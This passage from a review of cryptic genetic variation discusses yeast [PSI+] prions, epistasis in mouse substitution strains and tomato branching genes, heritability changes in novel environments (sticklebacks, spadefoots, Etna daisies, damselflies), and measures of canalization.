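Some of the disagreement may come from differences in strains and methods. Son (2025), in *Detection system− and strain−dependent diversity of de novo [PSI+] prion generation*, compared common laboratory strains using two kinds of test gene that work only when ribosomes read past a stop codon. In one strain, none of the [PSI+] lines isolated with the first test gene could be detected with the second. Two laboratories can therefore study different variants under the same name, or one can miss a prion that the other would detect. This could explain why a benefit seen in one study does not reappear in another, but a benefit that depends on so many details would be less useful to yeast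 in nature.

A different benefit, longer survival, has appeared in several strains. Wang, Melki and Kabani (2017), in *A prolonged chronological lifespan is an unexpected benefit of the [PSI+] prion*, left yeast in exhausted medium for 30 days. In one strain, about 15% of cells with a strong variant of the prion and 5% with a weak one could still form colonies, compared with 1% of cells without the prion. In another, about 55% of cells with the prion could, compared with 25% without it. The prion also improved survival in a third strain.

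Because the prion helped all three strains, the benefit need not come from hidden alleles that differ between them. The benefit also persisted after curing, although the cells had not reshuffled their genes through sexual reproduction. Wang and colleagues suggest that [PSI+] may induce a second prion that guanidine does not remove. Another group, using a harsher curing procedure, found that cured cells lost the longer lifespan. The experiment supports the claim that [PSI+] can help yeast, but not that it does so by exposing hidden variation.

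### Why yeast has kept the prion region

If the N and M regions served only to form a usually harmful prion, selection should tend to remove them. Tyedmers and colleagues report that the prion-forming region's unusual amino-acid composition and its ability to form prions have both lasted through more than 800 million years of fungal evolution. Wickner, Edskes and colleagues (2015), in *Yeast Prions*, dispute that the ability has been conserved, because they find it scattered among species with no consistent pattern.

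Selection could have kept the region for its other uses. When True and Lindquist deleted N and M in two of their strains, growth changed under some conditions, sometimes matching neither the [PSI+] nor the [psi−] version. Wickner and colleagues report that cells need the region for the normal breakdown of messenger RNA and for recovery from starvation, when it helps Sup35 gather into liquid droplets.

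The ability to form prions might then persist as a side effect. When researchers scrambled the order of the region's amino acids in five different ways, all five versions could still form a prion. A flexible region with roughly the right composition seems to be enough, so selection would not have to preserve a precise sequence. The prion would not need a special design to expose variation either. In simulated gene networks, most genes exposed variation when disabled, and *What is an evolutionary capacitor?* points out that forming a prion can also disable a gene's product. Partridge and Barton likewise regard the extra variation as a side effect of disrupted gene expression.

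They proposed competing strains with and without the N and M regions against each other in constant and changing environments. If strains with the regions won only when conditions changed, the evolvability hypothesis would gain support. But deleting the regions also removes their other functions, which might matter more in changing environments. A fairer test would use a version of Sup35 that performs those functions but cannot form the prion. *Deletion Analysis of Phase Separation, Amyloid Formation and Prion Propagation* (2026) examines how removing parts of the N region affects droplet formation, filament formation and prion inheritance. Such comparisons could identify a suitable version, unless the same stretch of protein is responsible for all three.

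## Genetic crosses and genome editing: where hidden variants lie and how they combine

Inhibiting a chaperone or inducing a prion changes the effects of many genes at once, so it seldom reveals which variants had been hidden. Geneticists can locate these variants by crossing strains. They can then use genome editing to build chosen combinations of variants and test whether the results were predictable.

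### Mapping a variant with no visible effect

To map a trait, researchers usually cross two strains that differ in it and look for chromosome regions associated with high or low values in the descendants. This fails if the strains look alike, so researchers first have to disturb development until a difference appears, for example by adding a mutation, destroying a cell or moving a chromosome into a foreign genetic background.

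Six cells in a row can form the vulva of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, through which it lays eggs and mates, but normally only three do. A neighbouring cell, the anchor cell, sends them a signal that acts through a chain of proteins called the Ras pathway. Milloz, Duveau and colleagues (2008), in *Intraspecific Evolution of the Intercellular Signaling Network Underlying a Robust Developmental System*, compared this process in different wild strains. Ras activity is about twice as high in the wild strain AB1 as in the standard laboratory strain, N2, yet both build the vulva from the same three cells. When the researchers introduced mutations or destroyed the anchor cell with a laser, the strains differed in how many cells joined the vulva.

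A threshold could normally hide this difference, as with hormone levels in hornworms. A mutation that weakens the signal could then leave AB1 with enough signal and N2 with too little.

*Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* mapped the difference between these two strains. Both carried a mutation that weakens the receptor for the anchor cell's signal, and fewer cells joined the vulva in N2 than in AB1. The researchers crossed the strains to breed 60 inbred lines, each with a different mixture of the two genomes, and counted vulval cells in every line at two temperatures. At 25.5°C, a region of chromosome I accounted for 27–34% of the variation among the lines, and a region of chromosome II for about 4%.

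Further crosses narrowed the first region to 183,000 DNA letters, in which the strains differed at only three places, one of them in the gene *nath-10*. A third strain shares AB1's version of *nath-10* but not AB1's versions of the other two places, and moving that strain's *nath-10* into N2 also raised the number of vulval cells. The *nath-10* change accounted for about 53% of the difference between the original strains.

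At 20°C the same region had no repeatable effect, even with the receptor mutation present, so revealing this variant took both the mutation and a higher temperature. The N2 version of *nath-10* probably arose in the laboratory, where it gave worms the competitive advantage described earlier. It therefore shows how to find a hidden variant but is a poor guide to the hidden variation in wild populations.

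In a second nematode study, *Extensive intraspecies cryptic variation in an ancient embryonic gene regulatory network*, Torres Cleuren, Ewe and colleagues (2019) removed two signals that help start gut development, SKN-1 and MOM-2. Without them, embryos from some wild strains almost never formed a gut, while most embryos from other strains still did. Genetic mapping traced this variation to several regions of the genome.

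### How common hidden interactions are

A foreign genetic background can reveal interactions across the whole genome. Each mouse chromosome substitution strain has one chromosome from a donor strain and the rest from a host strain. In *Genetic architecture of complex traits*, Shao, Burrage and colleagues (2008) measured 90 blood, bone and metabolic traits in 22 such strains, with A/J as the donor and C57BL/6J as the host. For 20 of the traits, replacing a single chromosome had a larger effect than the whole difference between donor and host.

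Liver fat shows how far these effects are from additive. Replacing any one of 15 chromosomes changed it significantly, by an average of 63% of the difference between the parent strains. If the effects were additive, replacing all 15 together would change liver fat by about 9.5 times that difference. But replacing every chromosome produces the donor strain, whose liver fat differs from the host's by only the parental difference.

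This doesn't require a separate interaction between each pair of chromosomes. Suppose that every donor chromosome adds one unit to an underlying score x, and that the trait moves from the host's value towards the donor's by

1 − e^(−x).

One replacement then moves the trait 63% of the way to the donor's value, a second adds 23 percentage points, and all 15 together bring it almost exactly to that value. As in Rendel's model, the same variants would be visible in the host, where the curve is steep, and hidden in the donor, where it is flat.

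*Genetic divergence and the genetic architecture of complex traits* (Spiezio, Takada and colleagues, 2012) compared these mice with two other sets. The donors for those sets, PWD and MSM, differ from the host at about four times as many places in their DNA. The table covers traits that differed significantly between the parent strains and that at least three replacements affected, and it gives effects as percentages of the difference between the parent strains.

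| Donor | Traits | Average effect of a significant replacement | Median sum of all effects | Significant replacements that went beyond the donor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/J | 41 | 76% | 790% | 2% |
| PWD | 22 | 153% | 752% | 12% |
| MSM | 22 | 47% | 372% | 0% |

Between 86% and 100% of these traits departed from additivity. Selecting only significant results tends to exaggerate effects, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the sums also include non-significant replacements. More distant donors did not consistently have larger effects. Spiezio and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes limit how much a trait can change, and the saturating curve is one simple way this could happen.

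The last column need not conflict with the 20 traits in which one replacement changed the trait by more than the parental difference. A replacement can do this by moving the trait away from the donor's value, or by passing that value by too little to be significant.

Some combinations may have been too harmful to study. Breeding problems prevented the researchers from replacing certain chromosomes whole, so they had to use parts of them. Spiezio and colleagues regard these problems as strong evidence of interactions that would affect survival or fertility.

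Interactions are also common in yeast. Karagiannis (2025), in *A mathematical framework for the quantitative analysis of genetic buffering*, describes a comparison of two strains that differ genetically about as much as two people do. Of the genes compared, 44 were essential for survival only in the first strain and 13 only in the second. Both strains grow normally with these genes intact, but deleting any one of them kills only one strain.

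The mouse results do not carry over directly to outbred populations. *Contrasting genetic architectures in different mouse reference populations* notes that other kinds of mouse cross, and genome-wide studies of people, mostly find loci with small effects. One likely reason is that researchers use substitution strains to measure the effect of a whole chromosome in a single uniform genetic background, whereas in outbred populations they usually estimate the effect of one locus averaged over thousands of backgrounds. Interactions that raise the effect in some backgrounds and lower it in others largely disappear from that average.

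### Two pairs of tomato genes

Crosses like these show that interactions exist but seldom identify the genes involved. In *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis*, Zebell, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2025) worked out, gene by gene, a small network that affects how often tomato flower clusters branch.

The team began with *J2* and *EJ2*, two genes that arose by duplication and can partly replace each other. Losing *J2* alone does not make the clusters branch. The team searched tomato genomes for variants near *EJ2* that might matter only when *J2* is missing. They selected two small deletions from 629 candidates, both in DNA that controls *EJ2* and each found in one wild species. Cultivated tomatoes carrying either deletion rarely branched. Without *J2*, plants with one deletion branched slightly more, and plants with the other had an average of five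 branches per cluster.

These plants had inherited large pieces of wild chromosome, so other genes could have been responsible. The team therefore edited the control region and obtained seven new versions. All seven caused branching, to varying degrees, in plants without a working *J2*, but none did in plants with one. Plants with these versions also did not develop the enlarged sepals and altered fruit that appear when both genes are lost completely.

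The deletions removed sites where other proteins attach, which led the team to a second pair of duplicated genes, *PLT3* and *PLT7*. When tested in tobacco leaves, the PLT3 protein switched on the normal control region of *EJ2* but not the versions with damaged attachment sites. Tomato plants lacking *PLT7* looked normal, plants lacking *PLT3* had a few branches, and plants lacking both produced masses of growing tissue.

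Next, the team crossed plants to combine changes in all four genes, using six edited versions of *EJ2*. Over four seasons in New York and Florida, they counted branches in 35,606 flower clusters from 216 genotypes.

Within each pair, the changes reinforced each other. Combining the loss of *J2* with an edited *EJ2* produced about 6 to 17 times the branching predicted by multiplying their separate effects. In the *PLT* pair, losing both copies of one gene and one copy of the other produced about 3.3 times the predicted amount. Partial redundancy should produce this pattern, because either gene can compensate for the other until both are weak.

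Between pairs, the changes masked each other. Zebell and colleagues described this with the equation

log(branches) = w + P + S − cPS.

Here w is the value for a normal plant, P is the effect of changes in the *PLT* pair alone, and S is the effect of changes in *J2* and *EJ2* alone. The constant c sets the strength of the masking. Changing the *PLT* pair in a plant that already has an effect S therefore adds P(1 − cS), not P, so the *PLT* genes have less effect as S increases.

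The table shows the factor by which a change in the *PLT* pair multiplies branching in each of three backgrounds. Zebell and colleagues report four of the values, and the two marked "about" follow from their equation.

| Change in the *PLT* pair | *J2* and *EJ2* normal | *J2* missing | *J2* missing, *EJ2* edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLT3* missing | 11.24 | 6.18 | about 1.7 |
| *PLT3* missing, one copy of *PLT7* lost | 81.30 | about 27 | 2.49 |

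The 1.7 comes from the natural logarithms of the two bottom-row values that the team reported. The logarithm of 81.30 is 4.40 and that of 2.49 is 0.91, so the third background shrinks the effect to 21% of its normal size. The equation shrinks every change in the *PLT* pair by the same proportion. The logarithm of 11.24 is 2.42, and 21% of that is 0.50, which corresponds to a 1.7-fold effect.

Masking here means a smaller fold increase in branching, but a masked change can still add more branches than an unmasked one. For example, if a normal plant has one branch per 100 clusters, an unmasked 81-fold increase gives it 0.8 branches per cluster, a gain of less than one. If a plant with *J2* missing and *EJ2* edited already has four branches per cluster, a masked 2.49-fold increase brings it to ten, a gain of six. A low starting number also explains how the loss of *PLT3* can be almost invisible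 in an otherwise normal plant despite its 11-fold effect.

The counting method may have exaggerated the masking. The team recorded any cluster with more than 60 branches as having 60, and left out clusters that had turned into masses of growing tissue. Both choices would make the most heavily mutated plants look less branched. These choices are less likely to explain why losing *J2* alone, which causes no visible branching, reduces the effect of *PLT3* from 11.24-fold to 6.18-fold.

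### When the release of variation is predictable

The equation uses one number to describe all the interactions between the two pairs. A more conventional model with 42 such numbers fitted only slightly better, explaining 83% of the deviance (a measure of variation) in branch counts, compared with 82% for the equation. A model with no interactions, in which the effects of different genes multiply, explained 59%. When the team fitted the equation without one season's data and then used it to predict that season, the equation explained an average of 89% of the variation in branching. It also predicted genotypes left out of the fitting well.

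A researcher who did not know about *J2* and *EJ2* would find branching in the same plants unpredictable. If they introduced the *PLT* changes in the bottom row of the table into three tomato varieties, branching might increase 81-fold in one, 27-fold in another and 2.5-fold in the third, and the *PLT* genes would not explain the difference. Much of the apparent unpredictability of hidden variation could likewise come from unmeasured genes, as in simulated gene networks.

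Knowing which genes belong to the network is not enough to predict what an untested allele will do. Zebell and colleagues also disrupted a gene from another family whose proteins were predicted to attach to the *EJ2* control region. This changed the shape of the leaves but did not make the clusters branch, even in plants without *J2*. Three single-letter changes within the attachment sites did not affect branching either. The equation can predict the effects of new combinations only for alleles whose individual effects are already known.

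Researchers can sometimes work backwards from visible defects to hidden differences. Félix (2007) found that related *Caenorhabditis* species had evolved different vulval signalling while the normal pattern of cells stayed the same. *Predicting Phenotypic Diversity and the Underlying Quantitative Molecular Transitions* used a mathematical model of the signalling network to infer such molecular changes from the defects seen when development is disturbed. This required a computer because the pathways are too interconnected to link molecular changes to defects by intuition.

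Whether two genes count as interacting also depends on what researchers expect from genes that do not. The usual expectation for growth is the product of the separate effects. If one mutation reduces growth to 0.7 of normal and another to 0.5, the double mutant should grow at 0.35. Karagiannis proposes a different expectation for mutations that act in parallel, so that neither acts on what the other has left. Each mutation is then described by the ratio of lost growth to remaining growth, which is 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the first and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the second. The ratios add up to 1.43, so in the simplest case, where colonies grow at a steady rate, the double mutant should reach

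1/(1 + 1.43) = 0.41.

A double mutant that grew at 0.38 would grow faster than the first rule predicts and slower than the second predicts. In published yeast data, the product rule consistently underestimated the growth of double mutants whose genes did not seem to interact, and allowing for parallel action largely corrected this. Some reported buffering may therefore result from the choice of rule.

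### From chosen mutations to wild populations

The tomato network has four genes, and the team worked in a nearly uniform genetic background with changes chosen to be strong enough to measure. Traits that depend on hundreds of loci may not follow such a compact equation. Wild plants would also vary in many other genes that affect branching, and most natural variants are probably milder than the complete loss of a gene.

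It is also unclear how often the revealing combinations occur in nature. The two natural *EJ2* deletions came from different wild species, and the *J2* mutation that first revealed the gene's role came from a third. A wild plant would combine them only through hybridization or a new mutation. But many relatives of the tomato lack *J2*, so *EJ2* variants that are hidden in tomatoes may have visible effects in those species. Zebell and colleagues suggest that this network has helped branching diversify in the tomato family, but they note that testing the idea will require identifying the responsible variants in many more species.

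None of these experiments measured whether the released traits would help in the wild. In nematodes, *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* notes that an abnormal pattern of vulval cells can impair egg-laying and may prevent mating with males. The tomato team counted branches, not surviving offspring. More branches could mean more flowers, but the plant must also ripen the fruit, and the most extreme mutants produced growing tissue in place of normal clusters.

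## Breeding studies: whether heritable variance rises in new environments

To measure how much heritable variation a whole population shows when its surroundings change, researchers raise relatives in two environments and estimate the genetic variance in each. Crosses between chosen strains can locate a hidden variant, but they don't measure this variation. The variance is much greater in the new environment in some populations, but stays the same or falls in others. Across studies, the average change is close to zero.

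### Estimating genetic variance from relatives

In a half-sibling design, each father mates with several mothers. His offspring by different mothers share only him as a parent, so if they differ on average from another father's offspring, the likely cause is the alleles the two fathers passed on. A father passes on half of his alleles, so his offspring deviate from the population average by, on average, half of his alleles' summed effects. Halving every deviation divides the variance by four, so the additive genetic variance is four times the variance among the fathers' offspring averages.

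A full-sibling design needs only one clutch or litter from each pair of parents. Full siblings share alleles from both parents, so researchers double the variance among families to estimate genetic variance, instead of multiplying it by four as they do for half siblings. But full siblings also share a mother, and can resemble each other because, for example, her eggs were unusually large. They can also inherit the same pair of alleles at a locus, which makes them more alike when one allele is dominant. Doubling the family variance therefore gives a broad-sense estimate, which mixes additive variance with dominance, epistasis and often maternal effects. A half-sibling design gives a narrow-sense estimate, which aims to include only the additive variance.

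In either design, researchers split each family between the two environments. If family averages are further apart in the new environment, genetic variance has risen. The measurements must come from the first generation exposed to the new conditions, because selection there soon changes allele frequencies.

### Why heritability can mislead

Heritability is the share of a trait's total variance that is genetic. The rest, called residual variance, comes from sources such as chance events in development and differences in food. Because heritability also depends on residual variance, it can rise without an increase in genetic variance or stay the same despite one.

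| | Usual environment | Both variances double | Only the residual variance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive genetic variance | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Residual variance | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Heritability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Response to selection, relative to the usual environment | 1 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

The bottom row assumes that the same top fraction of animals breeds in each case, so the response is proportional to the additive variance divided by the trait's standard deviation. When both variances double, a researcher who compared only heritabilities would conclude that nothing had changed, although the population could evolve 41% faster. When only the residual variance halves, the same researcher would wrongly report that hidden variation had been released.

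Comparing the variances directly can also mislead, because they change with the overall size of the trait. If heat doubled the length of every wing, for example, the variance in wing length would rise too. Researchers often correct for this by using the coefficient of variation, which is the genetic standard deviation divided by the trait's mean. But this coefficient can rise just because stress lowers the mean. If the average number of eggs falls from 100 to 50 and the genetic standard deviation stays at 10, the coefficient doubles from 10% to 20%, although genotypes differ by no more eggs than before.

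### Sticklebacks, farmed shrimp and dung flies

Oceanic threespine sticklebacks vary little in size, yet they have repeatedly and rapidly evolved smaller bodies after colonizing many freshwater lakes and streams. *Cryptic Genetic Variation and Body Size Evolution in Threespine Stickleback* (2010) describes how Katrina McGuigan's team raised fish from an oceanic population at high and low salinity. Genetic variance in body size was low at high salinity and significantly greater at low salinity. *Feed competition reduces heritable variation for body weight in Litopenaeus vannamei* gives the team's estimates of additive variance as 0.085 at high salinity and 3.289 at low salinity, a 39-fold rise. The exact ratio means little, because the high-salinity estimate is so close to zero that a small error in it would change the ratio greatly.

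The same paper reports a smaller rise in farmed shrimp, whose ancestors had always had as much food as they could eat. Under restricted feeding, the variance due to the effects of each shrimp's genes on its own weight rose from about 0.75–1.15 to 2.26–3.17. Average weight fell from 16.8 to 14.9 grams, so larger animals cannot explain the rise. But a shrimp that eats more also leaves less for its neighbours, and the paper concludes that this competition reduced heritable variation in weight overall.

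David Berger and colleagues reported in 2011 that high temperatures reveal hidden variation in the organ in which female dung flies store sperm. Some females have three storage compartments and others have four. As with the broken wing vein in Waddington's flies, heat could simply have brought more females close to the threshold for a fourth compartment.

### Spadefoot tadpoles fed on shrimp

Most tadpoles eat detritus, which is mainly decaying plant and animal matter. In the spadefoot toad genus *Spea*, tadpoles that eat shrimp can develop into carnivores with short guts and large jaw muscles. The related genus *Scaphiopus* has no carnivorous form, so biologists use it as a stand-in for the ancestors of *Spea*.

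In *Diet and hormonal manipulation reveal cryptic genetic variation* (2010), Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and Crespi split nine full-sibling families of *Scaphiopus couchii* between a diet of ground fish food, which resembles detritus, and one of brine shrimp. They measured the tadpoles eight days after hatching.

| Trait | Family variance on detritus | Family variance on shrimp | Heritability on detritus | Heritability on shrimp |
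|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.0005 | 0.0054 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Developmental stage | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gut length | 0.0028 | 0.0060 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Jaw muscle width | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Family variance in body length rose about elevenfold while total variance fell slightly, so the higher heritability reflects a real increase in differences between families. The result for gut length is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two heritabilities overlap. Jaw muscle width is a real example of the problem with ratios, since its family variance and total variance both nearly doubled and its heritability stayed at 0.19. Its coefficient of variation among families also rose, from 2.8% to 4.2%, but with only nine families this could be chance.

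The shrimp diet raises levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. When the researchers gave the hormone to tadpoles on the detritus diet, heritability rose for gut length and developmental stage, did not change significantly for body length, and fell for jaw muscle width. The hormone may therefore be part of the mechanism, but it cannot be the whole mechanism, because it lengthened the gut whereas the shrimp diet shortened it.

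Maternal effects could have inflated these full-sibling estimates. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues reduced this risk by breeding from adults that had lived in similar laboratory conditions for two to three years, and found no link between a mother's condition and her offspring's traits. Mothers could still have differed in ways their condition did not reflect.

### Crowded tadpoles and unfamiliar day lengths

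*Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* (2026) tested whether crowding changes the effect of the shrimp diet. The researchers collected eight egg clutches of another species, *Scaphiopus holbrookii*, and raised the tadpoles in groups of three or eight with unlimited food.

| Trait | Heritability in groups of three, detritus → shrimp | Heritability in groups of eight, detritus → shrimp |
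|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 → 0.24 | 0.27 → 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.03 → 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.06 → 0.05 |

Shrimp raised the heritability of the first three traits in crowded tadpoles and lowered it in uncrowded ones. If this pattern is right, a study that tested only one level of crowding could have reported that shrimp released hidden variation or that they suppressed it, depending on the level.

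The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. All eight differences have p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, even the fall in the heritability of tail depth from 0.06 to 0.05. The researchers resampled their model 10,000 times and then compared the resampled heritabilities as if each were a separate observation. More resampling makes such p-values smaller but adds no families, and the experiment had only eight families. The eggs also came straight from wild mothers, so maternal effects are harder to exclude than in the 2010 experiment.

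Comparing familiar and unfamiliar conditions has a further weakness, because the unfamiliar environment may also be colder, poorer or darker, and any of these could change the variance whether or not the population had met it before. Johansson, Watts and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Natural selection mediated by seasonal time constraints increases the alignment between evolvability and developmental plasticity*. They raised damselfly families from northern Sweden and from Poland under the day lengths of both regions, so each set of day lengths was familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other.

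Unfamiliar day lengths did not increase the total genetic variance in body size, mass, wing length and development time. Polish families tended to vary more in development time under northern day lengths, but Swedish families showed no such increase under southern day lengths. If only the Polish families had been tested, the result might have looked like a release of hidden variation.

The damselfly study may not have been a demanding test of whether heritable variance rises in new environments. Johansson and colleagues point out that selection may still act on the genes that control responses to day length, or may have done so until recently. The southern populations also have to finish developing before the season ends, although they have more time.

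### Daisies on Mount Etna

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, but Walter, Monro and colleagues (2026) worked in the field. *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance* covers two Sicilian daisies of the genus *Senecio*, one from low on Mount Etna and the other from lava flows above 2,000 metres. The team mated each father to three mothers and planted 19,232 seeds at four elevations between 500 and 2,000 metres.

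In both species, genetic variance in survival was near zero at the native elevation and significantly greater at the elevation where the other species lives. Genetic variance in development time changed in the opposite direction in the same plants. It was more than twice as large within the native range as at its edge or beyond, although the evidence for this change was weaker in the high-elevation species.

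Some of the rise in survival variance may come from scaling. Walter and colleagues divided the variance by the square of average survival, and fewer plants survived at the novel elevations. If survival fell from 80% to 40%, the scaled variance would quadruple even if the absolute differences between genotypes stayed the same. The scaled variance is still the right measure for predicting adaptation, because selection depends on how well a genotype survives compared with the others, but it is weaker evidence that hidden alleles have gained larger effects.

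More genetic variance in fitness also doesn't guarantee that a population will survive long enough to adapt. In an earlier *Senecio* experiment, *Hidden genetic variation in plasticity* (2023), genetic variance in fitness tripled in the novel environment while average fitness fell by 87%. The genotypes that did best in the novel environment did worst at the native site, where selection would therefore tend to make them rare.

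### What the meta-analyses found

In 2015, Corlett Wood and Edmund Brodie published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies to compare G-matrices between environments. A G-matrix lists the genetic variance of each trait and the covariance between each pair of traits. The matrices often differed considerably between environments, but the novelty of an environment did not predict how much. Wood and Brodie suggested that the lack of an objective measure of novelty might explain this.

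In 2017 Piotr Rowiński and Björn Rogell compared animals in stressful and benign conditions and found no consistent change in heritability. But when they measured variation with coefficients of variation, both genetic and residual variance were higher under severe stress, as in the middle case of the heritability table. The increase appeared in life-history traits, such as survival and fertility, but not in body measurements.

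The two results are compatible because Wood and Brodie studied novelty, while Rowiński and Rogell studied stress, which a population may have met many times. Wood and Brodie also compared sets of traits, so a rise in one trait could offset a fall in another. Scaling may explain part of the contrast between life-history traits and body measurements, because severe stress often sharply lowers average survival and fertility, which raises their coefficients of variation. The Etna results only partly fit the pattern, because genetic variance rose in survival but fell in development time, which is also a life-history trait. Desert locusts don't fit it, because in a 2021 study cited by Riley and colleagues, stress increased additive variance most in the traits least related to fitness.

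Riley and colleagues classified environments by the population's history rather than by whether each study called them "novel". They combined 37 comparisons from 21 studies, all measured within one generation of exposure. The average standardized change in genetic variance was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.36). Individual results differed greatly, and about 96% of the variation among them was beyond what chance would produce.

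The breeding design explained about a third of this variation. In narrow-sense studies, genetic variance was significantly lower in novel environments (an average change of −0.45). In broad-sense studies it was higher (0.40), but the confidence interval included zero. An earlier meta-analysis by Daniel Noble, Reinder Radersma and Tobias Uller (2019) had found the same split, with a fall in half-sibling studies and a rise in full-sibling ones. The two analyses drew on some of the same studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

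The spadefoot estimates are broad-sense, and some of the increase could come from maternal effects. A mother's large eggs might give her offspring little advantage on an easy diet but a considerable one on a hard diet, which would increase the differences between families without any release of additive variance. The stickleback result is stronger evidence because the researchers estimated additive variance specifically.

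The lower additive variance in novel environments also conflicts with the prediction that populations under long stabilizing selection should usually show more variance when a new environment changes which loci have large effects. Riley and colleagues suggest that stress may make genotypes more alike by triggering the same general response in all of them or by restricting growth. They could not test this, because most novel environments in their sample were also stressful. Some of the environments may also have been less new to the populations than published descriptions implied. In 2026, Walter and colleagues still described the meta-analyses as equivocal.

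### Whether the variance lies in a useful direction

Selection usually acts on several traits at once, so total variance is a poor guide to how fast a population can adapt. Suppose that body size and development time each have a genetic variance of 1 on a standardized scale. If the two are uncorrelated, a population can respond equally well to selection for any combination of them. If slow developers also tend to be large, with a covariance of 0.8, the total variance is still 2, but 1.8 of it lies along the line from small, fast developers to large, slow ones. Only 0.2 lies along the line from small, slow developers to large, fast ones. For the same strength of selection, the population would respond nine times as much along the first line as along the second.

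The damselflies showed a similar pattern. Northern day lengths signal a short season, and larvae raised under them develop faster and become smaller adults. Families that developed faster also tended to be smaller under northern day lengths, but the two traits were uncorrelated under southern ones. Genetic variation was therefore more closely aligned with the direction of the plastic response under northern day lengths (p = 0.048), although total genetic variation had not increased. The effect was similar in Swedish and Polish families, which suggests that it depended on the day length itself and not on whether that day length was new to the population.

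Noble, Radersma and Uller found that, across many species, plastic responses to novel environments tended to lie in directions with a lot of genetic variance. Johansson and colleagues report that the match was about as close whether the original studies had measured genetic variance in the ancestral environment or the novel one. A population should thus have plenty of variation with which to extend a helpful plastic response. If the response is harmful, selection has to reverse it, and much of the variation will lie along that same direction.

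A match with plasticity therefore does not guarantee a match with what selection favours. At 2,000 metres on Etna, selection favoured slower development in the low-elevation daisy, but genetic variance in development time was close to zero, so the trait could hardly respond. In *Environmental effects on genetic variance are likely to constrain adaptation in novel environments*, an analysis of leaf traits from the same planting, Walter and colleagues linked changes in genetic variance to low adaptive potential in the high-elevation species when it grew low on the mountain. They found smaller changes in the low-elevation species, which had more potential to adapt at the top.

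Researchers also cannot infer the cause of the variance from its shape. Cai, Melo and Des Marais (2025) explain in *Disentangling variational bias* that development, mutation, past selection, drift and migration all shape a G-matrix. Mutation accumulation lines can remove most of the effect of selection, but they do not separate developmental bias from mutational bias.

### Whether any natural adaptation began this way

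Sticklebacks are the best candidate. Oceanic populations still exist, so researchers can study a close relative of the ancestral population. In these fish, low salinity increases variance in body size, a trait that changed after sticklebacks moved into fresh water. *Evolution of growth by genetic accommodation in Icelandic freshwater stickleback* reports a similar pattern in growth. Freshwater sticklebacks in Iceland have evolved to grow faster than their marine ancestors, and marine families vary more in growth at low salinity than at high.

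In spadefoots, the effects of a shrimp diet on *Scaphiopus couchii* only partly match the traits of carnivorous *Spea*. The diet shortened the guts of *S. couchii* and probably increased heritable variation in gut length, and carnivorous *Spea* also have short guts. But the diet did not enlarge the jaw muscles, as it does in *Spea*, and did not clearly increase genetic variation in jaw muscle size. The crowding experiment may help explain the difference, since shrimp raised the heritability of jaw muscle area only in crowded tadpoles, and carnivorous *Spea* usually live in crowded ponds with plenty of shrimp.

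The spadefoot toad *Spea bombifrons* may show a later stage of the process. Where this species lives alone, its tadpoles can become omnivores or carnivores depending on diet. Where it competes with another spadefoot for detritus, nearly all become carnivores. Levis, Serrato-Capuchina and Pfennig (2017), in *Genetic accommodation in the wild*, measured nine genes in 36 tadpoles and found that the combined pattern of gene activity responded to diet only in tadpoles from places without the competitor. But the best statistical model included a regional difference in the response to diet for only one of the nine genes. The study supports genetic assimilation in the wild, but it did not test whether a new diet had first released the variation that selection acted on.

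None of these studies followed particular alleles from the ancestral population into its descendants. For sticklebacks, researchers would need to find alleles that affect body size in fresh water but not in the sea, and show that they spread after colonization. They would also need to know how those alleles entered the oceanic population. Freshwater fish that interbreed with oceanic ones could pass on alleles that selection had already favoured in lakes. These alleles would be hidden in salt water, but their usefulness in fresh water would come from that earlier selection rather than from chance accumulation.

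## Trait scatter and left–right asymmetry as measures of failing canalization

Breeding studies need large families of known parentage, so many researchers use simpler measures, such as how much the animals in a stressed population differ from one another or how much an animal's left side differs from its right. They often treat an increase in either as a sign that canalization is failing. But animals can become more variable without any release of hidden genetic variation, and left–right differences measure something other than canalization.

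### Three kinds of variation

Variation among genotypes is the difference between the averages of different genotypes in the same environment. Variation among environments, or plasticity, is the difference between the averages of one genotype in different environments. Random variation is what remains among genetically identical individuals in the same environment, because of chance and small, uncontrolled differences in their surroundings.

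Suppose that a researcher raises three moths from each of two clones at each of two temperatures.

| | Wings at 25°C | Wings at 32°C |
|---|---|---|
| Clone 1 | 19, 20 and 21 mm | 16, 18 and 20 mm |
| Clone 2 | 19, 20 and 21 mm | 20, 22 and 24 mm |

The variance among all six moths rises tenfold, from 0.67 mm² at 25°C to 6.67 mm² at 32°C. Of the extra 6 mm², 4 mm² comes from the new difference between the clones' averages and 2 mm² from greater scatter within each clone. Only the 4 mm² is released genetic variation. Moths of one clone carry the same alleles, so breeding from the longest-winged member would not lengthen the wings of the next generation. A researcher who did not know which moth belonged to which clone could measure the total rise but could not separate its two sources.

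Biologists call a genotype's resistance to random disturbance its developmental stability. According to *Environmental Stress-Dependent Effects of Deletions Encompassing Hsp70Ba*, researchers usually assess canalization from differences among individuals and developmental stability from deviations within one individual.

### Measuring scatter

The simplest test, the F-test, divides one group's variance by the other's. Pertoldi, Bundgaard and colleagues (2014), in *The phenotypic variance gradient*, found in simulations that this ratio has to reach about 2 to be statistically significant with 30 individuals per group, and about 1.5 with 60. Because the ratio varies from sample to sample, the test will miss a true ratio of 2 about half the time with 30 individuals per group. By the usual approximation for normally distributed traits, an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 2 requires about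 65 individuals per group, and the same chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5 requires about 190.

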